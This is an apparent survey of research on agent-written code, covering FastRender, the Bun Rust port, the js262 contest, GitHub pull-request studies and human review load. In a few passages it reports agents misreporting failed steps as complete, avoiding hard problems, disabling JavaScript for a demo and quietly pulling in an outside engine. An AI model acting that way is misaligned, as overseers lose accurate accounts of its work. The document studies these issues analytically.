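Cursor's project was larger and had less precise goals. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Wilson Lin reports that the agents worked on the browser, FastRender, for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. They ran mainly on GPT-5.2. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview, reports that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak, on several large machines.

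Cursor's agents first coordinated as equals through one shared file, which each agent had to lock before changing. Some agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. Carlini's locks probably caused less trouble because each covered a single task, so agents with different tasks didn't have to wait for one another. Cursor's agents also avoided difficult problems and made small, safe changes.

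Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes Cursor's final design, in which a planning agent is responsible for the whole project and can hand parts of it to other planners. The planners write no code but create tasks for worker agents, which each edit a separate copy of the code and report their results and concerns. Cursor removed an agent that checked and merged all changes because it had become a bottleneck.

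Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to work. Under that rule, a single typo could stop the whole system, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in one another's way. Without the rule, the agents' output peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. Lin says errors kept appearing but other agents soon fixed them, so the error rate stayed "small and constant". A release would still need a separate version of the code and a final round of repairs.

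When Cursor published the project on 14 January, the code apparently hadn't been through that last step. Two days later, the blogger embedding-shapes tried to build it and got 34 errors (*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, 2026). None of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly either. The blogger concluded that the browser had probably never been buildable, but this was wrong, or at least soon out of date. Willison had tried the browser by 19 January, and in the interview a few days later, Lin used it to open Wikipedia and the news site CNN, where the pages appeared slowly but were usable.

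The failed builds are consistent with Lin's claim of a constant error rate, because if agents always have a few errors left to fix, the whole program may never compile. But Lin published no error counts, and the claim covers errors such as typos and changed function names, which the Rust compiler reports immediately. Hidden defects could increase while the number of these visible errors stayed constant. Lin mentions some hidden defects, including code that gradually used up memory or stopped because two parts were waiting for each other. Agents did not always notice such faults, and Cursor had to add tools that limited the resources a program could use.

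People also disagreed about how Cursor described the project. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works" in a post that drew over 6 million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build* (Goldman, 2026). That was a fair description of the later demonstration, but people who downloaded the code in the first days could not check it. The claim that the browser was built "from scratch" was less accurate. The agents had included and modified Taffy, an existing library that calculates the layout of many web pages. One agent added an existing JavaScript engine to avoid waiting for the others to finish theirs. Lin attributes this to instructions that didn't say which libraries the agents couldn't use.

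"Without human intervention" is accurate for the week-long run, during which nobody could steer the agents. But Cursor changed the harness and the instructions between runs, which mattered because the first simple version of the browser had a structure that could not grow into a full browser. In a later run, agents split the program into many independent parts. The code was badly broken at first, but they had it working again within a few days. This is one of the few reports of agents reversing an early structural mistake on a large scale, though Lin gives few details of how they did it or what state the code was in afterwards.

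Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) used automatic analysis to rate the structure of the program, which by then had over 3 million lines. FastRender scored 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of the systems the company sees, and 2.1 out of 5 for architecture. The company estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in a program with a score of 4.

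Software Improvement Group sells this kind of analysis, and the factor of four is a prediction from its rating, not a measurement of anyone changing the browser. The prediction may not apply to agents. In Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, agents used only slightly more tokens on messy code, although the projects were much smaller and their code was probably not as bad. The low score is still a warning for a company that expects people to maintain such a program.

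The blogger embedding-shapes, who couldn't get FastRender to build, then wrote a browser in three days by continuously directing a single Codex agent. It could display pages with ordinary formatting. According to Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, it had 20,000 lines of Rust and used no outside Rust libraries. The two browsers aren't equivalent, because FastRender was meant to do much more, including run its own JavaScript engine. But most of FastRender's extra code added no features that a visitor to a simple web page would notice.

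### Why the compiler was easier to check

Carlini's agents could run any valid C program through GCC to find out what the result should be. Cursor's agents had the official web standards in their repository and could compare screenshots of their browser with images of how a page should look. The standards are detailed, but an agent can misread them when writing its tests as well as its code. A matching screenshot shows only that one page looks right at one moment, and leaves untested what happens after a click or an hour of use.

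Browsers, like compilers, can be tested against an existing program as a reference. Cursor could have compared FastRender with an established browser more systematically, for instance by having both carry out the same actions on thousands of generated pages. The results would have been harder to compare than those of two compilers, because browsers may legitimately differ in small ways, such as how they draw text. Many business applications have no such reference, since the company wants the new program because nothing like it exists.

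The two projects differ in other ways that could explain why one ended in a more reliable state. They used different models, and Cursor used far more agents and deliberately gave up correctness at each commit for speed. The stronger evidence for a precise reference therefore comes from within the compiler project. Using GCC as a reference allowed 16 stuck agents to work on separate faults again, and random programs later exposed faults that years' worth of handwritten tests had missed.

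A reference implementation helps much less in finding structural defects. Agents had repeatedly compared the compiler's output with GCC's, but the unused optimisation, the built-in definitions and the awkward way of improving instructions all remained, and somebody had to read the code to find them.

### Later projects with stronger models

From May 2026 on, stronger models completed comparable projects with better results, and one of these projects went into everyday use. Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript applications. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language that requires programmers to manage memory by hand, and wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rules out many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents running mainly on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. Sumner works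 at Anthropic, which owns Bun.

The agents had an unusually good reference. They translated the old program file by file and kept its structure. Bun's test suite, with about a million assertions (individual checks of a result), worked on both versions because it was written in a third language. Two separate agents reviewed each piece of new code. They saw only the changes, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

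In one case, the new code passed an open connection to a library that would close it a moment later. But Rust would have freed the connection's memory as soon as the block of code ended, so the library would have used invalid memory and then freed it a second time. The code compiled without a warning, but a reviewing agent found the fault before the merge.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the agents took around 12 hours to fix about 1,600 compiler errors after the translation. Willison puts the cost at about $165,000 at list prices. Claude Code has used the Rust version since a release on 17 June. Willison reports that it started 10% faster on Linux and that hardly anyone noticed any other difference.

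That is stronger evidence than a test score, because many people use Claude Code every day. But Sumner supervised his agents much more than Carlini did. He spent about three hours planning the translation with the model, read the agents' output on most of the 11 days, and changed their instructions when something went wrong. The agents also started from a design that people had developed over several years. The port shows that agents can reproduce a large program with few visible regressions when the old version and its tests define correct behavior, which is a different skill from keeping a new design coherent.

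Costs have fallen for some projects built from scratch. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (Cheng, 2026) describes another C compiler written in Rust, which a system called Genesis built using the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The build took over 1,000 short agent runs in a little over 120 hours and cost $44, about 1/450 of what Carlini spent. Each agent could only propose changes, and later agents built on only the accepted ones. The repository has about 250,000 lines. The compiler passed one whole test suite and most of the tests from LLVM and Csmith.

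The price difference exaggerates the progress, since passing test suites is easier than building Linux. Opus 4.5 could pass the suites but could not build Linux. Cheng also reports that in a second compiler project, using the model GLM 5.2, the agents were repeatedly replaced without any loss in test performance. This kind of work can therefore avoid regressions, at least those that the tests can detect.

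A contest among models, *js262-faceoff* (Seconds_0, 2026), shows more clearly why complete tests matter. Each model had eight hours to write a JavaScript engine in C, plus one hour to finish up. The Claude models worked in sessions of at most 45 minutes and had to pick up the project from its files each time. The score was the share of 91,280 official test cases that the engine passed.

| Engine | Tests passed |
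|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.9% |
| QuickJS-NG, an established engine | 86.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.7% |

The gap of almost 33 points between Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 is large, even though each result comes from a single run and identical attempts varied a lot in later rounds. An engine that passes more of these tests than QuickJS-NG isn't necessarily better overall, because people have used QuickJS-NG in real applications and the tests don't measure everything that matters there.

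In a later round, agents in eight runs started from the best engine and tried to fix its 1,865 remaining failures without breaking any test that already passed. Five of the eight broke at least one and were eliminated. All five had checked for regressions on only a sample of the tests. The winner was the only agent to complete the full set. Two others also avoided elimination because they submitted exactly the version they had tested.

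Samples are risky here because a random 10% sample will miss a change that breaks two of 91,280 tests about 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). In another round, which rewarded speed, a regression in two tests disqualified an agent that had relied on samples. Carlini's fast mode had the same weakness for any one agent, but the 16 agents had different samples, so one of them would probably find the broken tests later. By then, other agents might already have built on the faulty change.

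The closest successor to FastRender is a browser that Claude has been writing for a programmer since early October. Rašić (2026), in *AI is building me a web browser*, wanted to see how a completely autonomous system would behave on a large project over a long time. After seven weeks, the browser could display a post on the social network X, which depends heavily on JavaScript. An agent had switched JavaScript off in FastRender when Lin demonstrated it in January. Agents can clearly build more without help than they could then, but one correctly displayed page is as weak a test for hidden defects as it was for Cursor's browser.

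## Public repositories: defects and upkeep after agent-written code is merged

Agents have opened hundreds of thousands of pull requests in public projects on GitHub. These projects publish their full history, so researchers can follow agent-written code for months after a merge and compare it with human-written code.

Studies of merged agent-written code mostly use three measures. Code churn is how much code is later rewritten. A revert is a commit that undoes an earlier change. A bug-introducing change is one that researchers identify as the source of a bug by tracing back from its fix. Churn is the least specific, because people also rewrite good code when they add features. Reverts and bug fixes are better evidence of quality, but they happen only after somebody has noticed a problem.

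### Five agents compared with people

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin) with 4,027 by people. All were from December 2024 to July 2025 and from projects with more than 100 stars. Kraishan followed the merged changes for 90 days.

The authorship labels come from AIDev, a public dataset whose makers looked for the traces that agents leave. Codex, Copilot and Cursor put their names at the start of the branch name, Devin has its own account, and Claude Code adds a co-author line to the pull request description. A label shows that an agent took part, but not who wrote each line. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) checked 325 merged pull requests with these labels. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67% of them, an agent and a person had both contributed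 in 22%, a person had made all the substantive changes in 6%, and the rest were unclear.

Kraishan searched the lines added in pull requests for eight kinds of security weakness, such as passwords written directly into the program. The search found at least one match in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code had the highest rate, 9.5%, but its pull requests were also much larger than the others. Per added line, all five agents differed negligibly from people. A match only suggests a weakness, and the search is easy to get wrong. An early version of one pattern also matched ordinary import lines, which inflated that category's count about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it.

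The agents differed more in how often a revert followed.

| Author | Pull requests | Share merged | Median changed lines | Revert within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 63 | 6.1% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 76 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 61 | 14.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 495 | 10.5% |
| People | 4,027 | 76% | 52 | 11.5% |

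Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people, and in opposite directions. Kraishan concludes that which agent a project uses matters more than whether an agent or a person wrote the code.

That conclusion may be too strong, because much of the comparison is between different projects. The human pull requests all come from 810 projects in which agents also worked, but only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests come from those projects. The revert rate for Codex covers 17,756 merged pull requests, so at least 8,000 of them must come from projects with no human pull requests to compare against. If those projects were less active, they would have fewer reverts regardless of who wrote the code.

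Kraishan also counted a revert whenever a later commit to the pull request's most-changed file had a message typical of a revert. This method includes commits that undo someone else's change to the same file, so the true rates are probably lower. It misses cases where maintainers replace faulty code without calling it a revert.

Kraishan measured churn as all later commits to that file per 100 lines changed in the pull request. The median was 5.3 for people and 0.5 for Claude Code, but differences in pull request size alone could produce most of that gap. For example, three later commits equal 5.8 per 100 lines for a 52-line pull request, but 0.6 for a 495-line one. The raw number of later commits was only negligibly lower for Claude Code than for people.

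### How long lines stay unchanged

Rahman and colleagues measured churn more precisely by following individual lines. They tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects until the end of 2025, and compared agents' lines with people's in the same project. They report a hazard ratio, which is the rate at which agents' still-unchanged lines are changed, divided by the same rate for people's lines. A value below 1 means that agents' lines tend to last longer.

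The ratio was 0.83 across all agents. It was 0.76 for the four that developers direct more closely (Codex, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) and 0.95 for Devin, which was not detectably different from people. These figures weight every pull request equally. When every line is weighted equally instead, a few huge pull requests dominate the result and no significant difference remains.

Rahman and colleagues illustrate this with 100 invented pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later. The other 99 add 10 lines each, which nobody touches. As a result, 91% of the added lines are later changed, but they all come from 1% of the pull requests.

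Other analysis choices also affect the results. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, ran 88 versions of the analysis on the same code. For the four more closely directed agents, nearly all versions suggested that their code lasts at least as long as people's. For Devin, 22 versions compared code across projects, and 15 of these showed its lines changing sooner than people's when every line counted as independent evidence. But one commit often changes many lines. When the researchers allowed for that, only 3 of the 22 still showed a difference, no more than after shuffling the authorship labels at random. They also repeated five published designs on their data, including Kraishan's, and could change each result by altering a single choice.

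Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, sorted later commits that changed agents' and people's code by purpose, in 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Overall, these commits changed agents' and people's lines at similar rates (hazard ratio 1.11, 95% interval 0.85 to 1.45), but bug fixes changed agents' lines at a 51% higher rate than people's (interval 6% to 116%). Within 180 days of the merge, a bug fix had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. People made more than half of the fixes to agents' code.

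This is the best evidence from public projects that agents' code causes extra repair work. Xia and Miller also found that when agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was a repair were about 8% higher. However, a line that a bug fix changes isn't always the faulty one, and the result depends on classifying commits correctly. Xia and Miller used keywords and, for unclear cases, a language model, and their labels agreed very well with a manual check of 100 commits. But when Rahman and colleagues repeated the design on their own data, they found extra repairs with some ways of classifying commits and not with others.

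A small error in classifying commits can create a large apparent difference between agents' code and people's. In their earlier work, Rahman and colleagues used "auth" as a keyword for security work. When the search included parts of words, "auth" matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to commits. Testing and security then seemed to account for 29.7% of the commits that changed agents' code and 18.8% of those that changed people's. When the search was limited to whole words, the shares were 3.9% and 3.5%.

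### Tracing bugs to the change that introduced them

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) traces bugs back from their fixes, using a standard method called SZZ. The method first finds commits whose messages contain words such as "bug", "crash" or "fix". For each line that such a commit changed or deleted, it then finds the last earlier commit that touched the line and marks that commit as bug-introducing. For example, if someone repairs the tool library's late fee by correcting line 40, SZZ attributes the bug to the earlier commit that last changed line 40.

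The researchers compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, with equal numbers from each project and period. They divided each project's time with agents into quarters. In every quarter, a smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of the people's contained a bug-introducing commit. The difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter, and its size was negligible even then.

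However, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues didn't match the pull requests by task, and they found that developers mostly gave agents repetitive, well-defined work, including documentation and build scripts. Correcting a typo in a manual is very unlikely to cause a crash, so a group with more such tasks will look safer. SZZ also misses bugs that consist of missing code, because a fix that only adds a missing check changes no older line that SZZ could trace. In CodeThread, missing or altered checks were among the differences that made agents' functions harder to build on.

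In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to check the code before and after 302,579 commits that bore an AI tool's mark. They found at least one new problem in 9.1% of the commits, and 484,366 problems in all. Most were minor (89.3% concerned maintainability, such as unused variables), and about one in seven in a manually checked sample was a false alarm. AI-marked commits removed slightly more maintainability problems than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed.

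Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. They give no figure for people, because they saw no reliable way to find code written without AI. The share therefore can't show whether AI-written problems last unusually long. Some of the individual cases show how a plain fault can get past everyone:

- In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, Devin added a call that uses a variable named `cache`, which the function never defines. The program stops with an error whenever it reaches that line. The maintainers fixed it after 42 days.
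- In a test script for Intel's depth cameras, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant. The script failed at that point until a maintainer added the definition three weeks later.

Static analysis can find both faults in seconds, so they survived more because of gaps in these projects' checks than because they were hard to find.

### Structure and duplicated code

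On SlopCodeBench, agents' programs were much more repetitive than human projects. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, found the opposite in public projects. They searched for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and worked out which function or file each comment referred to. They matched 7,471 files and 36,855 functions and similar units with human code of similar size from the same project, written before the project's first marked AI code.

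In the AI-written files, 14.3% of lines were duplicates, compared with 27.6% in the human-written files. Nearly all of the difference came from code that recurred in several files. The two groups differed very little on dozens of structural measures, including cyclomatic complexity.

The duplication figures from Mao and colleagues contrast less with SlopCodeBench than they seem to, because the code was produced differently. Most of the marked code came from general chat models, chiefly ChatGPT, and a person had chosen each piece, fitted it into the project and thought it worth labelling. On SlopCodeBench, agents extended whole programs and nobody edited the result. The figures therefore suggest that AI-written code need not be repetitive when people select and place it, but they provide little evidence about agents that work alone for many sessions.

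Mao and colleagues also found that commits with AI-written code drew more follow-up changes within 30 and 90 days and took longer to settle. But the comparison favored human code, which the researchers took only from periods when a project had reached a mature size and was no longer growing or shrinking quickly. They set no such condition for the AI-written code, so some of its extra changes may come from busier periods.

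The studies disagree about security. Mao and colleagues' analysis tool gave fewer warnings for AI-written code than for human-written code (10.0 per 1,000 lines against 13.6), but about the same number of high-risk ones. Xia and Miller used a different tool and found 1.14 times as many security warnings per line in agents' code as in people's, and 1.51 times as many serious ones. The studies differ in their tools, periods and kinds of AI assistance, so these results don't show whether people or AI write safer code.

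### Before and after adopting Cursor

In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied how whole projects change after their developers start using an agent, which individual pull requests don't show. They examined 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, and dated each adoption by the first commit of a Cursor configuration file. They compared these with 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor but were similar in language, age and recent activity.

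Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the adopting group. Suppose that projects average 200 static analysis warnings before adopting Cursor and 290 six months later. If similar projects without Cursor went from 210 to 240 over the same months, about 30 of the 90 extra warnings would probably have appeared anyway. The estimated effect of Cursor is therefore 60 warnings, rather than the 90 that a simple before-and-after comparison would give. The two groups don't need to start at the same level.

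The comparison assumes that the groups would have kept changing at the same pace without Cursor, which nobody can observe directly. He and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' trends in the months before adoption, which makes the assumption more plausible. The assumption would still fail if developers tended to adopt Cursor just as they were starting a big new feature.

| Measure | Average change after adoption | When |
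|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% (not significant) | +55% in the first month, +15% in the second, then no significant gain |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | Large gain in the first two months, then no significant gain |
| Warnings from static analysis | +30.3% | Lasting |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | Lasting |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) | No clear effect |

In the first month after adoption, adopters added roughly three to five times as many lines as expected. By the third month that gain was gone, but the extra warnings and cognitive complexity (summed over the whole program) remained. The monthly estimates run to six months after adoption.

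Much of the increase in warnings and complexity came from the projects' growth. In a second model that accounted for a project's size and recent history, Cursor had no separate effect on warnings and raised complexity by only 9%. A team that wrote the same amount of code by hand might therefore have ended up with about as many warnings, but maintainers have to deal with them either way.

He and colleagues also found that projects with more warnings and complexity went on to add less code. This fits the idea of technical debt, but it doesn't explain the whole slowdown, because they estimate that complexity would have had to increase about threefold to cancel the gain from Cursor. They think many developers probably tried Cursor eagerly, became frustrated and used it less. A configuration file shows that someone set Cursor up, but not that anyone kept using it. The increases in warnings and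 complexity were larger in projects where Cursor's users wrote most of the commits, which supports the view that Cursor caused them.

Many projects in both groups probably used other AI tools, so the results measure the effect of adding Cursor to whatever developers were already using. Agents were also much weaker at the time than they are now.

### What the histories leave out

Except for the Cursor comparison, these studies mainly judge code that a project accepted. How strictly reviewers treat agents can therefore make agents' code look better or worse than it was when written. In this invented example, a project receives 100 changes from an agent and 100 from people.

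| Review | Author | Faulty when written | Merged | Faulty among the merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter for the agent | Agent | 30 | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| | People | 15 | 90 | 10 (11%) |
| More lenient for the agent | Agent | 20 | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| | People | 20 | 85 | 5 (6%) |

In the strict-review case, the agent writes twice as many faulty changes as people do, but reviewers reject half of its work, including 25 of its 30 faulty changes. A researcher who saw only the merged code would rate the agent slightly better than people. In the lenient-review case, the agent and people write equally good code, but reviewers accept all of the agent's changes and catch 15 of the people's 20 faulty ones. The agent then looks more than three times as bad as people.

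Selection may also help explain why projects merged 83% of Codex's pull requests but only 54% of Devin's. Developers who use Codex normally look at its work before opening a pull request, so they can discard a bad attempt without leaving a trace. Devin opens pull requests from its own account, where failed attempts remain visible. This difference perhaps also helps explain why fewer reverts followed Codex's pull requests.

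Xia and Miller found some evidence that review matters. They compared the rate at which later commits changed agents' lines with the rate for people's lines. The ratio of the two was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of a project's pull requests that were merged without review. However, the six project characteristics they examined together explained only 6% of the variation between projects, and careful projects may differ from careless ones in many other ways.

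Unmarked AI use in the human group makes the two groups look more alike. Suppose that 10% of agents' changes and 5% of people's are faulty, and that a fifth of the supposedly human changes are really an agent's. The human group then appears to have a fault rate of 6%, so agents' changes seem about 1.7 times as likely to be faulty as people's, instead of twice as likely. Mao and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing human code from before a project's first marked AI use, but this means the two groups come from different periods.

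Differences in the tasks are harder to remove. Teams choose which tasks to give to an agent, and to which agent, so a low revert rate may mean that the agent is good or that its users give it easy tasks. Random assignment would separate these explanations, but none of these studies could assign tasks. All of them cover public projects, and a company that requires tests and a review for every change may get different results. Most of the code dates from 2025 or earlier, although Xia and Miller followed projects until May 2026.

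Finally, faults that nobody has found don't show up in a project's history. In December 2024, Devin added a web request without a time limit to a search tool for AI agents, so the program can wait forever if the other server never answers. Liu and colleagues found the request unchanged in the latest version, so measuring churn, reverts or bug fixes would not reveal the fault.

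## Human review when agents multiply the amount of code

Code review is often the only chance for a person to notice a defect that the tests missed. But agents have made code much easier to write, and reviewers have no more time to review it than before.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how much careful review adds to automated tests. Four maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) judged 296 patches by agents as if they were real pull requests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The patches came from five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and all but 31 had passed SWE-bench's hidden tests.

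The maintainers also judged 47 human patches that their projects had already merged and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests.

The maintainers refused patches mainly because they didn't solve the reported problem, broke other code, or were poorly written, for instance because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more acceptable patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially worse code than the Anthropic models.

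The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the complaints about quality. All five models are now old. The reviewing conditions were also unusual, because METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. The experiment shows what attentive reviewers can find in small patches, but reviewers with a long queue may find much less.

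### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells customer support software told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026, together with logs of their AI use. (The lead researcher is the same as in the study of projects that adopted Cursor.)

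The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025, and the company labeled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The researchers compared developers' output before and after they started using AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and found about a 1.5-fold increase. The rest of the rise happened for all developers at once in early 2026, so AI may or may not have caused it.

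The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so the developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company coped mainly by moving reviews to AI.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
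|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. If the shares in the table apply to those months, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

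The median reviewer left comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. A silent approval can follow a careful review, because a good change may need no comment. But it seems unlikely that the need for comments fell by half just as changes were getting larger.

When people reviewed them, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more human comments, but no more rounds of revision. The 20% figure is based on elapsed time, which includes time spent waiting in a queue, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

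Across the company, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours to merge at the peak in 2025, and this threshold then fell. Among pull requests with a written human comment, it rose from about 63 hours to 114 at its peak and was still about 73 in 2026. Merging got faster again because fewer changes went through careful review, and late in the period the company began letting AI approve some changes automatically.

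### What a stable revert rate can show

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and it didn't rise when developers started using AI. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say it can't rule out slower or less visible damage. That seems right, because developers would have had to revert more of the new code if it had often broken the product in obvious ways.

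Less obvious faults take longer to notice, and the company had fewer people reading each change. AI-authored changes also became most common only in the last few months of the study, which left little time for anyone to find their faults. Structural defects such as duplicated code may never lead to a revert.

Rapid growth also makes the measured revert share lower than the true rate. Suppose developers undo 2% of pull requests, each one three months after its merge, and the number of pull requests grows by 10% a month. This month's reverts then undo work from a month with only three quarters as many pull requests, so they equal about 1.5% of this month's pull requests. The true rate could rise to almost 2.7% before the measured share reached 2%. Most real reverts probably happen within three months, which would make the distortion smaller.

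Bug fixes grew faster than other work. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Some of those fixes may have repaired old bugs that nobody had found time for, and others new ones. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no access to the company's issue tracker. They also classified pull requests mainly by title, and AI tools write more uniform titles than people do.

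Another check counts against a wave of repairs after AI-authored pull requests. In the week after one, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests, but also 4.8 points more likely to open one for a new feature, so these authors seem to have been busier in general. The check doesn't count fixes by colleagues, and it can't show whether a fix touched the same code.

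The stable revert rate is therefore consistent with either stable quality or a growing number of unnoticed faults. To find out which, the company could ask experienced engineers to carefully review a random sample of the merged changes that no person had read.

### More code but few more releases

Other developers' extra code seems to have produced much less finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

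| Activity | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times (180% more) |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times (30% more) |

To explain why the effect shrinks, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing or preparing a release. The results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor replacement for human effort. If a stage gives both inputs equal weight and both start at 1, its output is

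output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code with the same human effort raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. (The equal weights are only for illustration.)

The model is consistent with review holding back releases, but the data don't show that review is the cause. Some of the extra code probably belongs to small projects that never have a release, and developers may also be putting more changes into each release. The cause matters for hidden defects because a delay protects users if people are using it to check the code, whereas larger releases would bring users more unread code at a time. Demirer and colleagues could judge software quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, so their results can't show which is happening.

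### Why reviewers miss gradual decline

Even with enough time, a reviewer can easily miss a structural defect, because a pull request mainly shows the lines a change adds or removes. When an agent at the tool library writes the third copy of the late-fee calculation, the reviewer sees only a short calculation that gives the right amount. In the forge program from SlopCodeBench, a new option would have appeared as two more branches in the same style as the ones above them.

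To object to a change, a reviewer has to know the rest of the program or spend time exploring it. *Beyond the 'Diff'*, the paper that introduced the term "agentic entropy", describes how developers can lose their mental picture of how a program fits together when agents change it faster than people can follow. The paper calls this loss cognitive debt, because the deficit is in people's heads and not in the code. Developers who understand the program less well miss more of the later deviations from its design, and those deviations make it still harder to understand.

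The paper also describes a "reviewer's paradox", in which agents write more code and reviewers scrutinize it less, until approval becomes a formality. The silent approvals at the company fit this description. But the paper is mainly conceptual. It doesn't measure the loss of understanding or its effect on later reviews, and one of its main sources on cognitive debt is an experiment in which people wrote essays.

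Some more direct evidence from programming comes from randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The participants were developers learning an unfamiliar code library. Those who used AI understood the library less well afterwards and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they were not significantly faster. This makes cognitive debt plausible, although learning a library is different from maintaining a program for years.

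Bodkin and colleagues also found that reviewers of leading open-source AI projects now write fewer comments per line of code. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". As a remedy, they propose an audit in which an independent auditor chooses a piece of work and the people responsible have to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, development of that work stops until they can. Such an audit could reveal that nobody knows why a program skips Sundays, but preparing for it would take time from people who are already short of it.

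Reviewers could also save time by relying on the agent's account of its work. *Beyond the 'Diff'* proposes recording an agent's plans and tool calls and comparing them with written design rules. In its web shop example, the recorded plan would show that the agent intended to query the database directly, which breaks a rule. This helps only if the record is accurate. Agents in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues often reported failed steps as complete. If a progress note wrongly lists loan renewals as finished and tested, neither a reviewer nor the agent in the next session has an obvious reason to check them again.

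### What AI reviewers catch

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people should stop reviewing agents' code altogether. It claims that agents' errors are often invisible to someone reading the changes, that waiting for human approval wastes the time agents save, and that agents could do everything a reviewer does, faster and at lower cost. The evidence so far supports much of this criticism of human review, but whether the proposal would work depends on how many errors AI reviewers catch.

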